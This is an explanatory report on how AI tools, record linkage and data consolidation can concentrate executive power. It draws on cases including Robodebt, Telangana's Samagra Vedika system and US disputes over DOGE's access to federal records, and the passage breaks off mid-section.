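# How AI-assisted government decision-making could concentrate state power: policy simulation, joined-up data and weakened accountability

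## How governments decide, and what limits executive power

In AI-assisted government decision-making, officials use machine-learning models (programs that learn patterns from data), policy simulations and linked databases to plan budgets, draft rules, decide individual cases and run security operations. These tools can make a government better at its job, but they can also shift decisions from legislatures, courts and voters to a president, prime minister or cabinet. How serious that danger is depends on how governments make decisions and what limits their leaders' power.

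### The three branches

Most constitutions divide government into three branches. The legislature, a parliament or congress, makes the law and authorises taxes and spending. The executive carries out the law. It consists of the head of government or state, the ministers, and the agencies under them, from the tax office to the army. The courts interpret the law and settle disputes about it, including claims by citizens that the executive has exceeded its powers. The separation between executive and legislature varies by country. In the United Kingdom, the prime minister normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, the elected chamber, so the executive usually gets its bills through. Americans elect their president separately from Congress, and the two often disagree.

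All three branches already use AI. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe a US federal judge who consulted AI on the plain meaning of words in a statute, and report that a fifth of state legislative staff in the US said they used it. They call AI a power-enhancing technology, meaning that it adds to the power of whoever uses it, whether they want to spread power or concentrate it. But the executive has the most to gain from tools that search records and save staff time, because it holds most of the government's records and employs most of its staff.

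### One decision, from data to review

A recent change to Universal Credit, Britain's monthly payment to households on low incomes, shows how governments ordinarily make decisions. From April 2017 the payment included an amount for each of a family's first two children but, with some exceptions, nothing for later children. In November 2025 the government announced that it would remove this two-child limit.

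Officials first needed data and a forecast. *Removing the two-child limit on Universal Credit* (2025), by the Department for Work and Pensions, describes how the department made its forecast using a microsimulation, a model that applies the rules of a tax or benefit to a sample of households and adds up the results. The sample came from the Family Resources Survey, which covers the UK population. For each future year, the model compared incomes under the existing rules with incomes under the new ones to estimate the policy's effect. It estimated that 450,000 fewer children would be in relative poverty, after housing costs, in the financial year ending 2030. The model is static, meaning that it doesn't account for changes in behaviour. It leaves out the possibility that some parents will work less because the benefit has risen, or that some families will start to claim because the award is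 higher. The department published these limitations alongside the estimate. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) published the same estimate in its independent assessment, *Autumn Budget 2025*, and put the eventual cost at around £3 billion a year.

The two-child limit in Universal Credit was set by an Act of Parliament, so removing it required another Act. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) record that the Commons passed a separate resolution to authorise the spending, and that a minister formally declared the bill compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Valerie Vaz MP's *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill* (2026) reports that MPs voted 256 to 73 against a clause requiring the government to review the Act's effects on poverty. The bill became law on 18 March 2026 and took effect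 on 6 April.

A rule affects a family only through a decision on that family's claim. The department adds up the amounts for which a household qualifies and subtracts deductions for its earnings and other income. At the 2025–26 rate, the amount for most children was £292.81 a month. A family with three children, all born after the limit began, would have had £585.62 for them under the old rule and £878.43 under the new one, before deductions. Families already on Universal Credit did not have to apply because the department updated their claims automatically, according to the UK government's *Two-child limit scrapped* (2026). The Independent's *50,000 families to gain nothing after two child benefit cap* reported the department's own analysis, which found that about 50,000 of the affected families stood to gain nothing because a separate cap on a household's total benefits cancelled out the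 increase.

The last step is review. A claimant who thinks the sum is wrong can ask the department to look at it again, then appeal to an independent tribunal. Parliament can also review the forecast. In April 2026 an MP asked whether the 450,000 figure had allowed for the benefit cap, and a minister replied a week later (*Universal Credit*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The MP could ask such a precise question because the department had already published its method.

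### Formal and practical limits

Some of the constraints on ministers in this case were legal. Formal limits on an executive include statutes, which define what it may do; budgets, which fix what it may spend; and judicial review, in which a court decides whether an official act was lawful. How well these limits work depends on the people who apply them. The vote of 256 to 73 is a small example of how a government with a majority can decline to have its work examined.

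Other limits come from the difficulty of governing. Information is scattered across agencies, there are too few inspectors to visit every business, and procedures take months. The officials who know the work may object, delay, or talk to a journalist. Few of these obstacles began as safeguards, yet they restrain a leader who wants to do something unwise or unlawful. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former US Justice Department attorney, argued that the real constraint on American presidents has always been practical, not constitutional. A president has nearly three million employees and cannot know what most of them are doing. Rozenshtein quoted Harry Truman's prediction of what would follow when his successor, General Eisenhower, sat in the Oval Office giving orders: "And nothing will happen." "Always" is too strong, since Rozenshtein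 also names cases in which the Supreme Court ruled against presidents who claimed emergency powers. But most decisions never come near a court, and much of the restraint on those decisions is practical.

Two US Supreme Court justices made a similar point about the police in *US v. Jones* (2012). Officers without a valid warrant had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and followed it for four weeks. Justice Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for that long would have required a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important case could have justified the expense. Justice Sotomayor added that limited police resources and community hostility ordinarily check abuse, but that cheap, secret tracking evades both.

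The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a police force can afford 10,000 working days of surveillance a year, and that following one person for a month takes 200 of them. It can follow 50 people. If software cuts the work to two days, the same budget covers 5,000 people, though the legislature has passed nothing and no court has ruled. A hundredfold saving is not fanciful for some tasks. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse video, in which 20 people now do what once took 2,000. (That is a measure of labour, and no guide to accuracy.)

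Scarce resources also force officials to choose. A police force that can follow only 50 people has to rank its suspects and has some reason to begin with the most dangerous. According to Rozenshtein, Congress relied on this selectivity when it set harsh penalties, assuming that prosecutors would pursue serious offenders and let most trivial breaches go. An executive able to detect and punish every breach would impose far more punishment than Congress intended, under the same statutes. Making information easier to combine similarly removes a practical limit on the state. When each agency kept its own files in its own format, compiling everything the state knew about one person was slow, even if the law allowed it.

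Law can partly replace the practical limits on surveillance that technology removes. All nine justices in *Jones* held that the police tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. But the majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device, and Sotomayor warned that this reasoning might offer little guidance where the police could track a phone or a car without touching it. Alito thought legislation was the better answer and cited wiretapping, which Congress promptly regulated with a comprehensive statute after a 1967 ruling on electronic eavesdropping. He also observed that by 2012 neither Congress nor most states had passed similar laws on GPS tracking by the police. An agency can therefore escape a practical limit as soon as it buys a new system, while a legal replacement has to wait for a legislature to act.

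### State capacity and the concentration of power

Inefficiency also does harm. An understaffed ministry is slow to abuse its powers, but it is just as slow to pay pensions. Despite his warnings, Rozenshtein wants government to use AI and expects it to bring faster service, better compliance with the law and less bias. State capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, is different from concentration of state power. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people effectively make the decisions and fewer others can see, refuse or reverse them.

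Suppose a tax office buys software to compare tax returns with bank records, and it then finds twice as much fraud as before. Each taxpayer it pursues still receives a letter giving the reasons and can appeal to a tribunal. Auditors can inspect the criteria the software uses to pick cases, and the legislature gets a yearly account of the results. The office has gained capacity while remaining subject to the same checks.

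A second office could have the same software and records, but with a system that also lets the minister raise the risk score of a named person, a newspaper's staff or an opposition district without logging the change. The people targeted would receive the same letters as everyone else. Under the old arrangements, the minister would have had to ask an inspector to open those cases, and the inspector might have refused or told someone. In this office, inspectors do not know that the minister has intervened, so they cannot do either. Taxpayers can appeal against their bills but cannot find out why the office chose to investigate them. The office may catch as much fraud as the first one, in which case its published results would not reveal the difference.

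Both offices depend on what the political scientist James Scott called legibility, the state's ability to identify and compare people, land and property from a distance. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he traced it through permanent surnames, numbered roads, land registers and censuses. In Florence's 1427 census, a third of city households declared a second name, compared with only a tenth of those in the countryside, where the state had less presence. Scott observed that a government needs the same kind of information whether it means to deliver welfare benefits or monitor its political enemies. That information is also selective. Eighteenth-century German foresters counted little besides saleable timber, then replanted the woods in uniform rows of a single species. Yields were good for nearly a century, until the soil was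 depleted and disease and storms damaged the trees.

A state that knows little about its people can also fail to protect them. The economist Brad DeLong made this point in *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott in the same magazine, with the case of Flavius Apion, a late Roman landlord whose hired men beat his tenants. The emperor Justinian worried about such private forces but could do little about them, because his officials could see little of what happened in the countryside. Better records might not have helped, since Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy and records incriminating him would have passed through his hands. Scott did not oppose all planning. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he blamed the worst disasters of state planning on the combination of an ambition to remake society, a state with unchecked power to attempt it, and a public too weak to resist.

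The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but struggled to reach subjects who lived far from court. Modern democracies are weak in despotic power and strong in infrastructural power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to being strong in both.

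In Mann's terms, the honest tax office has gained infrastructural power. The minister in the other office has also gained a little despotic power, but could not use it without the infrastructure. Mann treated the two kinds of power as independent in principle, but thought that a state with more infrastructural power was more likely to exercise despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on his work, adds that this danger is greatest in wartime, and that the same infrastructure gives companies and civic groups ways to contest what the state does.

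### From the telegraph to AI

New technology has often extended the reach of central governments. Rozenshtein recounts how Abraham Lincoln used the telegraph to centralise command of the Union armies in the American Civil War, and how computers later made the modern administrative state workable. In 1984 Mann wrote that the state already stored a mass of information about everyone and could recall it at once, but he doubted that such techniques favour rulers for long. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a tool for temple and palace accounts and helped sustain the first empires. Once alphabets made it easier, traders and small city-states adopted it and came to rival those empires. AI may spread in the same way. Legislators, journalists and claimants' lawyers can already buy much of the technology, but not the state's records or its authority to act on them.

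Governments now apply AI to four parts of their work. They join records, so that officials in one agency can see information that only another agency used to hold. They forecast, using models that range from household simulations, like the one behind the 450,000 figure, to language models that stand in for the public. They make decisions, using software to draft rules, score claims and set awards. And they direct the inspectors, police officers, soldiers and civil servants who carry out those decisions, and whose slowness or refusal has often constrained leaders.

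## How records held by separate agencies are joined, and how the joins go wrong

A welfare office may need to know whether a claimant owns a car, but only the vehicle licensing agency has that information. Data integration lets officials search or use separate agencies' records together, so the welfare office can look up the answer itself. But agencies often give the same person different ID numbers, and one clerk may type "Mohammed" where another types "Mohd". Whoever joins the files has to decide which records describe the same person, and then what the combined records imply about that person. Governments have made serious mistakes in both decisions.

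### From separate files to a single profile

The UK's Ministry of Justice joins records from courts, prisons and probation with Splink, an open-source program that its staff wrote. According to the *Splink Master Record*, the ministry's public description of the tool, analysts first extract records from each system. They then standardise the fields by putting names in capitals, removing invalid postcodes and writing every date of birth in the same format.

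The next step is record linkage, which means deciding whether two records in different databases describe the same person. The older magistrates' court system holds 19.6 million records and the probation system 2.4 million, which makes about 47 trillion possible pairs, too many for any program to usefully compare. Linkage software therefore sorts records into blocks that share a detail, such as birth year, and compares only the pairs within each block. If a person's birth year is wrong in one database, the software may never compare their two records.

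For each remaining pair, Splink calculates the probability that both records belong to the same person. It treats pairs above a chosen threshold as matches, groups the matched records into clusters and gives each cluster a new identifier. A profile built from a cluster can mix two people's histories if one of the links is false.

Officials can then use the profile in several ways. Court staff in England and Wales look up a defendant's probation records when preparing a case for sentence. In a pilot in Essex, the ministry sends the police a daily list of people on probation to find out whether any have been arrested. Amnesty International (2024) describes other uses in a technical study of welfare systems: removing apparent duplicates from a benefit roll, checking whether a household meets a rule such as "no car", and ranking households by signs of wealth such as electricity consumption.

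The last step is to act on the result. Most of the ministry's matching is automatic, but in some uses the software lists possible matches and a staff member chooses between them. This is a form of human review, in which an official must check an automated output before it takes effect. Staff can also record a correction so that the same false link does not return.

### Who can search the joined records

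Governments can join data without putting all of it in one place, but the simplest design is for each agency to send a copy of its records to a single store. Analysts can then search everything at once and look for patterns that nobody specified in advance. But the copies go out of date, and an error that one agency corrects may remain in the store. Whoever runs the store can also search it without asking the agencies that collected the data. Ann Lewis, a former director of technology services at the US General Services Administration, writes that American attempts at centralised data stores have had mixed success, partly because officials underestimated the cost.

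Lewis prefers a shared query layer, the pattern Estonia used for its national data exchange. Each agency keeps its own records and answers defined questions through an API, a structured channel between programs. The tax office might tell the welfare office whether a person's income was above a limit last month, but not who employed them. The tax office decides what to share, with whom and when, and it can log every request. This makes open-ended searches harder but not impossible, because an agency allowed to ask about one person may be able to ask about ten million, one at a time.

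A third approach adds new software on top of the existing databases. Palantir's commercial product Foundry, for example, connects to an organisation's systems and maps their different fields to common objects, such as a person or a payment, which staff then search on one screen. The software may read records in place or keep synchronised copies. Although the agencies keep their old systems, a user with broad permissions can see much the same records as the owner of a central copy. Who holds power therefore depends less on where the records are stored than on who grants access and who reads the access logs.

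All three designs make it harder to uphold purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another without new legal authority. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venzke (2025) argues for temporary links, each for a single project. He notes that a US commission on federal data recommended such links after rejecting one vast clearinghouse. Temporary links give officials a reason to state their purpose each time, but they would not suit a service that must check claims every day.

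### How a program decides that two records match

Splink uses the Fellegi–Sunter method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969 and which the justice ministry calls the industry standard. The method treats every field as a piece of evidence. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the mathematics, defines two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors.
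- *u* is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. It measures coincidence.

When a field agrees, it adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. When it disagrees, it adds log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative. Each additional point doubles the odds that the records match. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Death registrations to Census linkage project* (2013), agreement counts most on a field that rarely agrees by chance, such as date of birth, while disagreement counts most on a field that is stable and well recorded, such as sex.

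Suppose a welfare office compares a claimant with one entry in a register of ten million car owners. The name and date of birth match, but the address does not. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Agrees | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.26 |
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 |
| First name | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.49 |
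| Address | Differs | 0.80 | 0.001 | −2.32 |
| **Total** | | | | **+25.00** |

A score of 25 multiplies the odds of a match by about 34 million. But if the claimant appears in the register once, the odds that any particular entry is theirs start at only about one in ten million, which subtracts 23.25 from the score and leaves 1.75. The odds of a match are then 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%, so two records with the same full name and date of birth would still have almost a one-in-four chance of belonging to different people. If the address had also agreed, the probability of a match would have been above 99.99%.

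If one person in 20 has the claimant's surname, instead of one in 200, the probability that the two records belong to the same person drops from 77% to 25%. A program that gives every surname the same weight will therefore make more false matches among people with common names. The method also assumes that fields vary independently. A father and son who share a name and an address break that assumption, because the software counts the surname and the address as separate evidence of a match, even though they share both because they are family.

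No one knows the true values of *m* and *u* either, because that would require already knowing which records match. The Australian statisticians estimated them with an algorithm that alternates between predicting which pairs match and revising the probabilities to fit those predictions. The UK ministry asks staff to judge a sample of pairs by eye, but warns that their judgements vary and cannot be treated as the truth.

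Someone has to set the threshold for how closely two records must agree to count as a match. A high threshold misses true matches, so a car owner may keep a benefit meant for the poor, while a low one attaches other people's cars to claimants who have none. The choice can affect thousands of people without coming before a legislature. Untidy data makes the trade-off worse. According to Venzke, California's unemployment system froze or delayed payments to millions of people, often because of typing errors, nicknames, inconsistent hyphens, or names too long for the database.

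### Searching for rare cases

Even a very accurate search produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a government checks the records of 50 million people for a kind of fraud that 5,000 of them have committed. The software finds all 5,000 and wrongly flags only 0.05% of everyone else, but that is still about 25,000 people. Of the 30,000 people flagged, five in six are innocent.

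A smaller share of flags are wrong if investigators begin with a narrower group. Among 50,000 records that contain the same 5,000 cases, an identical error rate adds only about 23 wrong flags. The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common the offence is among the people searched, and a vendor's accuracy figure leaves that out. This is called the base-rate problem, and it also arises when US officials run large lists of voters through the SAVE citizenship system, because few people on those lists are likely to be non-citizens.

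A list that is five-sixths wrong can still be useful, because it narrows the search from one guilty person in 10,000 to one in six. An investigator who checks each name before taking any action will quickly clear most of the innocent people on it. The harm comes when an agency treats a flag as proof and acts on it without checking.

### Robodebt: a wrong inference from matched records

Australia's Robodebt scheme did that. The welfare department had compared benefit claims with tax records for years, and at first it treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer opened the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payment details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to reveal a large overpayment. This account comes from the public inquiry's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the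 Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

From 2015 the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, with as little staff time as possible. It wrote to people and told them to explain online why their declared income differed from their employer's figure. If someone did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply confirmed that the employer's total was right, software divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the stated period of employment. If the average was high enough to have reduced the person's benefit, the department raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

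For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no earnings in that time. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, the A$26,000 becomes A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$13,000 as undeclared income for the period on benefits. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight, and an income of A$1,000 would have cancelled it, the person would appear to owe A$6,500, plus an A$650 penalty.

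The sum would have been correct if the employer had given exact dates, but employers only had to report the financial year. Even with exact dates, the sum could be wrong if a person's earnings were irregular. Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, said in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the department's data showed stable fortnightly earnings for only 7% of claimants. The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight so that help would arrive when income stopped.

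This calculation did not need machine learning. The department no longer had to prove a debt before demanding the money, and it could now make such demands on a very large scale. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact, so it could have expected to use averaging on most recipients. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

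Many claimants never received the letters because the department used old addresses. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people online. Claimants had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some people died by suicide.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. An early briefing to ministers accepted that legislation would be necessary, but the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal. It also found that in 2017 another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints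 about government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister.

In Robodebt, the executive avoided a debate in Parliament by changing how it calculated past benefits without changing the law. In the Royal Commission's view, a bill to recalculate past benefits by averaging would certainly have met opposition there. The effect on Parliament was similar to ministers knowingly taking its power, although officials had kept the Cabinet itself uninformed.

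The checks that should have exposed the scheme failed for years. In April 2017, after the officials' assurances, the Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law, and ministers cited the report against their critics. Carney told the University of Sydney that the tribunal ruled against averaging 220 times. The government never appealed those rulings; an appeal would have taken the question to a higher level, where rulings became public. According to Carney, the tribunal heard only five in every 10,000 of the unlawful debts. Claimants had a legal right to appeal, but few could tell from the debt notices what the department had done.

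Two claimants took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who said in September that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The second case ended in November, when the court declared the same.

The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but the inquiry found that the scheme had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, AAP News reported. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people in June 2026, which took the total cost to the government above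 A$2.4 billion.

### Samagra Vedika: the wrong person's car

In the Indian state of Telangana, the fault lay in matching records to the right people. The state's Samagra Vedika system searches up to 30 government databases to build profiles of its 30 million residents. Posidex Technologies first built the system for the Hyderabad police in 2016. The state began using it that year to check who qualified for subsidised food, and by 2018 had extended it to most welfare schemes. This shows how a tool for investigating suspects can become a routine check on everyone who asks the state for help.

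The databases have no common identifier. Amnesty International inferred from a presentation the state gave to the World Bank that the software compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. A family with a four-wheeled vehicle cannot receive subsidised food, so one false match with a vehicle record is enough to exclude it.

This happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that the software confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the software, but had to supply reasons and evidence. Bee traced the car to its real owner with help from a charity. The officials accepted that there had been an error, but then refused her again, saying her family's income was too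 high, which the investigation found was also untrue.

It is hard to tell how many others lost food in the same way. The Pulitzer Center reports that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, but that count includes two years before the system began. The Deccan Chronicle later cited records that put total cancellations since the state's creation in 2014 at only 411,306, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.

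In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify in person the cards it had cancelled since 2016, about 1.9 million by the petitioners' count. The News Minute reported that the judges wanted to know how officials had applied the 17 criteria used to cancel the cards. By July the state had received 491,899 applications for a fresh check and decided 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471 of those it decided, or 7.5%.

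The investigation treats 7.5% as a minimum error rate, but the figure covers only people who applied and whose cases the state had finished. It is weak evidence about those who had died, moved away or never heard of the review. It also doesn't separate errors caused by false matches from those with other causes. The state had claimed that it attached a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. It rejected more than nine in ten of the applications it reviewed. That would support its claim that most of the cancellations were sound if its reviewers were reliable, but Bee's experience is a reason to doubt that they always were.

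Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of Telangana's information technology department, defended the system to the reporters, saying that in-person inspections had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. Indian welfare schemes do have a long history of officials diverting supplies and of people making false claims. But the state called the system transparent while refusing to release its source code, because Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit Posidex's general matching product with invented records, and gave up because access cost too much. In the Netherlands, a court halted SyRI, a system for linking records to find welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not verify how it worked.

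Amnesty also identified a financial incentive that could lead a state to lower the match threshold. A state that has paid for a fraud detector must find enough fraud to justify the expense, and it will find more with a lower threshold. But this also produces more false matches, which wrongly exclude more families.

Judges could correct individual cases, but slowly. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found two of the women who had petitioned it eligible for food, but The Reporters' Collective, which carried out the investigation, noted that the women would have to wait until the state next issued cards. When the state invited new applications, it assessed them with the same software, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

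### What matching does well

Human clerks also make false matches, and often more of them. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, training material from the Basque statistics office, compares a purely clerical exercise with computer-assisted matching in 1988 and 1990. The clerical method needed 3,000 clerks for six months and had a false-match rate of 5%. By 1990 the computer was handling 75% of the matches, and 200 clerks could finish the work in six weeks with a false-match rate of 0.2%. These large gains are in linkage alone, and they came from leaving the uncertain cases to people.

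Speed can matter as much as accuracy when linking records. Before Splink, analysts at the Ministry of Justice waited up to a year for linked data on courts and prisons. They now receive it weekly, with names removed, and can study how long cases take or whether a programme reduces reoffending. A false link in this dataset slightly distorts a statistic. The risk is higher when the ministry uses linked records operationally, because the wrong probation record could influence someone's sentence.

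Before Robodebt, Australia carried out about 20,000 reviews a year to find overpayments, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably already recovered most of the money worth recovering. The reviews began with the same tax data and much the same automated comparison as Robodebt. But staff concentrated on the cases most likely to involve an overpayment, which reduced the base-rate problem, and they got the missing facts from employers before raising a debt. Robodebt pursued hundreds of thousands of weaker cases and made the claimants find the evidence.

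Private companies often look for fraud in a similar way. Lewis reports that Bank of America screens billions of transactions with AI models and passes the suspicious ones to human analysts, while Capital One asks for extra proof of identity only when a risk score is high enough. She does not say how much fraud these methods prevent. A wrongly flagged customer may lose only a minute to an identity check, whereas a family in Telangana could lose its food for years.

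Existing records can also help people, as they did in the automatic increases to Universal Credit when the two-child limit ended. If a government matches records to enrol people automatically, a missed match leaves a person no worse off than before, provided they can still apply in the ordinary way. A false match costs the government money, and can hurt the recipient if officials later demand repayment. The underlying data must also be correct. According to Venzke, a US system that copied tax records into student aid applications in 2024 supplied the wrong income for about 15% of them, which changed how much aid those students were offered.

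## Federal data consolidation in the United States since 2025

American law has restricted how federal agencies share personal records since 1974. Since January 2025, the executive branch has tested those restrictions in one agency after another, and judges have had to decide how the restrictions apply to pension records, tax returns, personnel files and voter rolls. These disputes are the fullest recent evidence on whether law can restrain data integration when the integration is technically easy.

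### The Privacy Act and the rules on matching

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) traces the law to the enemies lists of the McCarthy and Watergate eras, government snooping on activists and federal employees, and the fear that computers would magnify such abuses. Schwartz and Trujillo work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents plaintiffs in one of the cases below.

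The Act turns purpose limitation into procedures. An agency may keep only the personal information it needs for a lawful task. It must publish a notice for each system in which it looks people up by name or number, stating what the system holds and who may see it. It may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. One exception lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their duties. Another permits disclosure for a "routine use", a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses, but they must publish each new one 30 days ahead and invite comments.

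In 1977 the federal welfare department compared benefit rolls with the federal payroll to find civil servants who were wrongly claiming welfare, and agencies came to treat such comparisons as allowed under the routine-use exception. Congress responded in 1988 with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. Before two agencies match records to check eligibility for federal benefits, or to recover benefit debts, they must now sign a written agreement that gives the purpose, the legal authority and the expected savings. A board in each agency must approve the agreement, and Congress receives a copy. Before cutting anyone's benefit, officials must normally verify the match independently, then notify the person and allow time to contest it. This rule forbids practices like Robodebt, which raised debts before anyone had checked the facts. But the 1988 definition of a matching programme does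 not mention voter registration, and it excludes some matching for tax and law enforcement.

The Privacy Act is weakest in its enforcement. It protects only citizens and permanent residents. They can sue for damages if they prove a deliberate violation and a financial loss, but the Act provides for court orders only in narrow circumstances, such as when an agency refuses to show people their own files. Plaintiffs who want to stop a whole programme therefore usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute that lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. The government argues that this improperly gets around the Privacy Act's limits, and the dispute arises in most of the recent cases.

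### The order on "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give officials designated by the president "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and software so they could find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or modify internal guidance that hindered data sharing. They also had to review their data access regulations, including their Privacy Act notices, and recommend which to drop. The order claimed "unfettered access" for the federal government to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by private companies.

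The government justified consolidation by saying that barriers between agencies cause duplication and hide overpayments and fraud. This argument has some force. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, and an agency that cannot see another's records will pay some claims it should refuse.

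The order could remove the executive's own obstacles, but it could not repeal a statute, and most of these instructions applied only "to the maximum extent consistent with law". An official who had refused a request by citing a departmental rule might find the rule gone, and would then have to cite the Privacy Act itself against an instruction from the president. The order also defined "agency" to exclude the Executive Office of the President, so its disclosure rules sent information towards officials the president had chosen but did not open the White House's own files to the departments.

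### Access by the Department of Government Efficiency

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was a temporary organisation that Trump created on his first day back in office to cut spending and modernise software. It placed small teams inside agencies and asked for access to their central systems. Its lawyers argued that the Privacy Act's exception for an agency's own staff applied, because team members worked for the agency that held the records and needed them for their duties. The lawsuits were largely about whether the teams really needed the records.

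Courts acted fastest on the Treasury's payment systems, which hold bank details for millions of people. A group of state attorneys general sued in February 2025, and a judge restricted access within a day. Judges later let DOGE staff regain access after they completed training and vetting.

About twenty DOGE staff obtained access to Office of Personnel Management systems holding employment records on tens of millions of past, present and aspiring federal workers. Workers and their unions sued in February 2025. Judge Denise Cote granted a preliminary injunction that June and ruled for the workers on 20 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026), Cote found no credible explanation of why modernising the agency required personal information, which earlier modernisation projects had done without. The government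 argued that the case was moot because DOGE's temporary organisation had ended in July and none of its remaining staff could open the records. Cote disagreed, because the executive order that created DOGE had also created a permanent office and the agency had tended to make improvements just before court deadlines. She has not yet decided on a remedy.

The Social Security Administration holds more sensitive data: earnings, bank details and some medical records for almost everyone in the country. In March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander barred DOGE's team there from accessing personal records but let it use anonymised data. She had concluded that the team was searching for fraud on little more than suspicion. The Supreme Court lifted her injunction on 6 June 2025, with three justices dissenting. Its short, unsigned order gave the team access to the records "in order for those members to do their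 work", without explaining why the work required them.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told Hollander's court. Members of the team had still had access to personal records after her March order barred it, and had passed data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to compare voter rolls with other data and overturn election results in some states. The department said it had not seen evidence that Social Security records reached the group. The correction came seven months after the Supreme Court had restored the team's access, so the justices had ruled on an inaccurate account of what the team was doing. (A separate dispute, over whether the public may see DOGE's own records, is before the Supreme Court.)

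### Sharing with immigration enforcement

The next set of transfers went to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. Many of these people pay tax, partly because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long assured them that it would keep their details confidential. Congress tightened that confidentiality in 1976, after Nixon tried to use tax files against opponents. One exception allows the IRS to share information for a criminal investigation if the investigating agency names the person, supplies an address and gives its reasons.

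In April 2025 the two departments agreed to use this exception for people under deportation orders. ICE then asked for the current addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied roughly 47,000. The exception is designed for investigators asking about one suspect at a time, but ICE used it to search in bulk.

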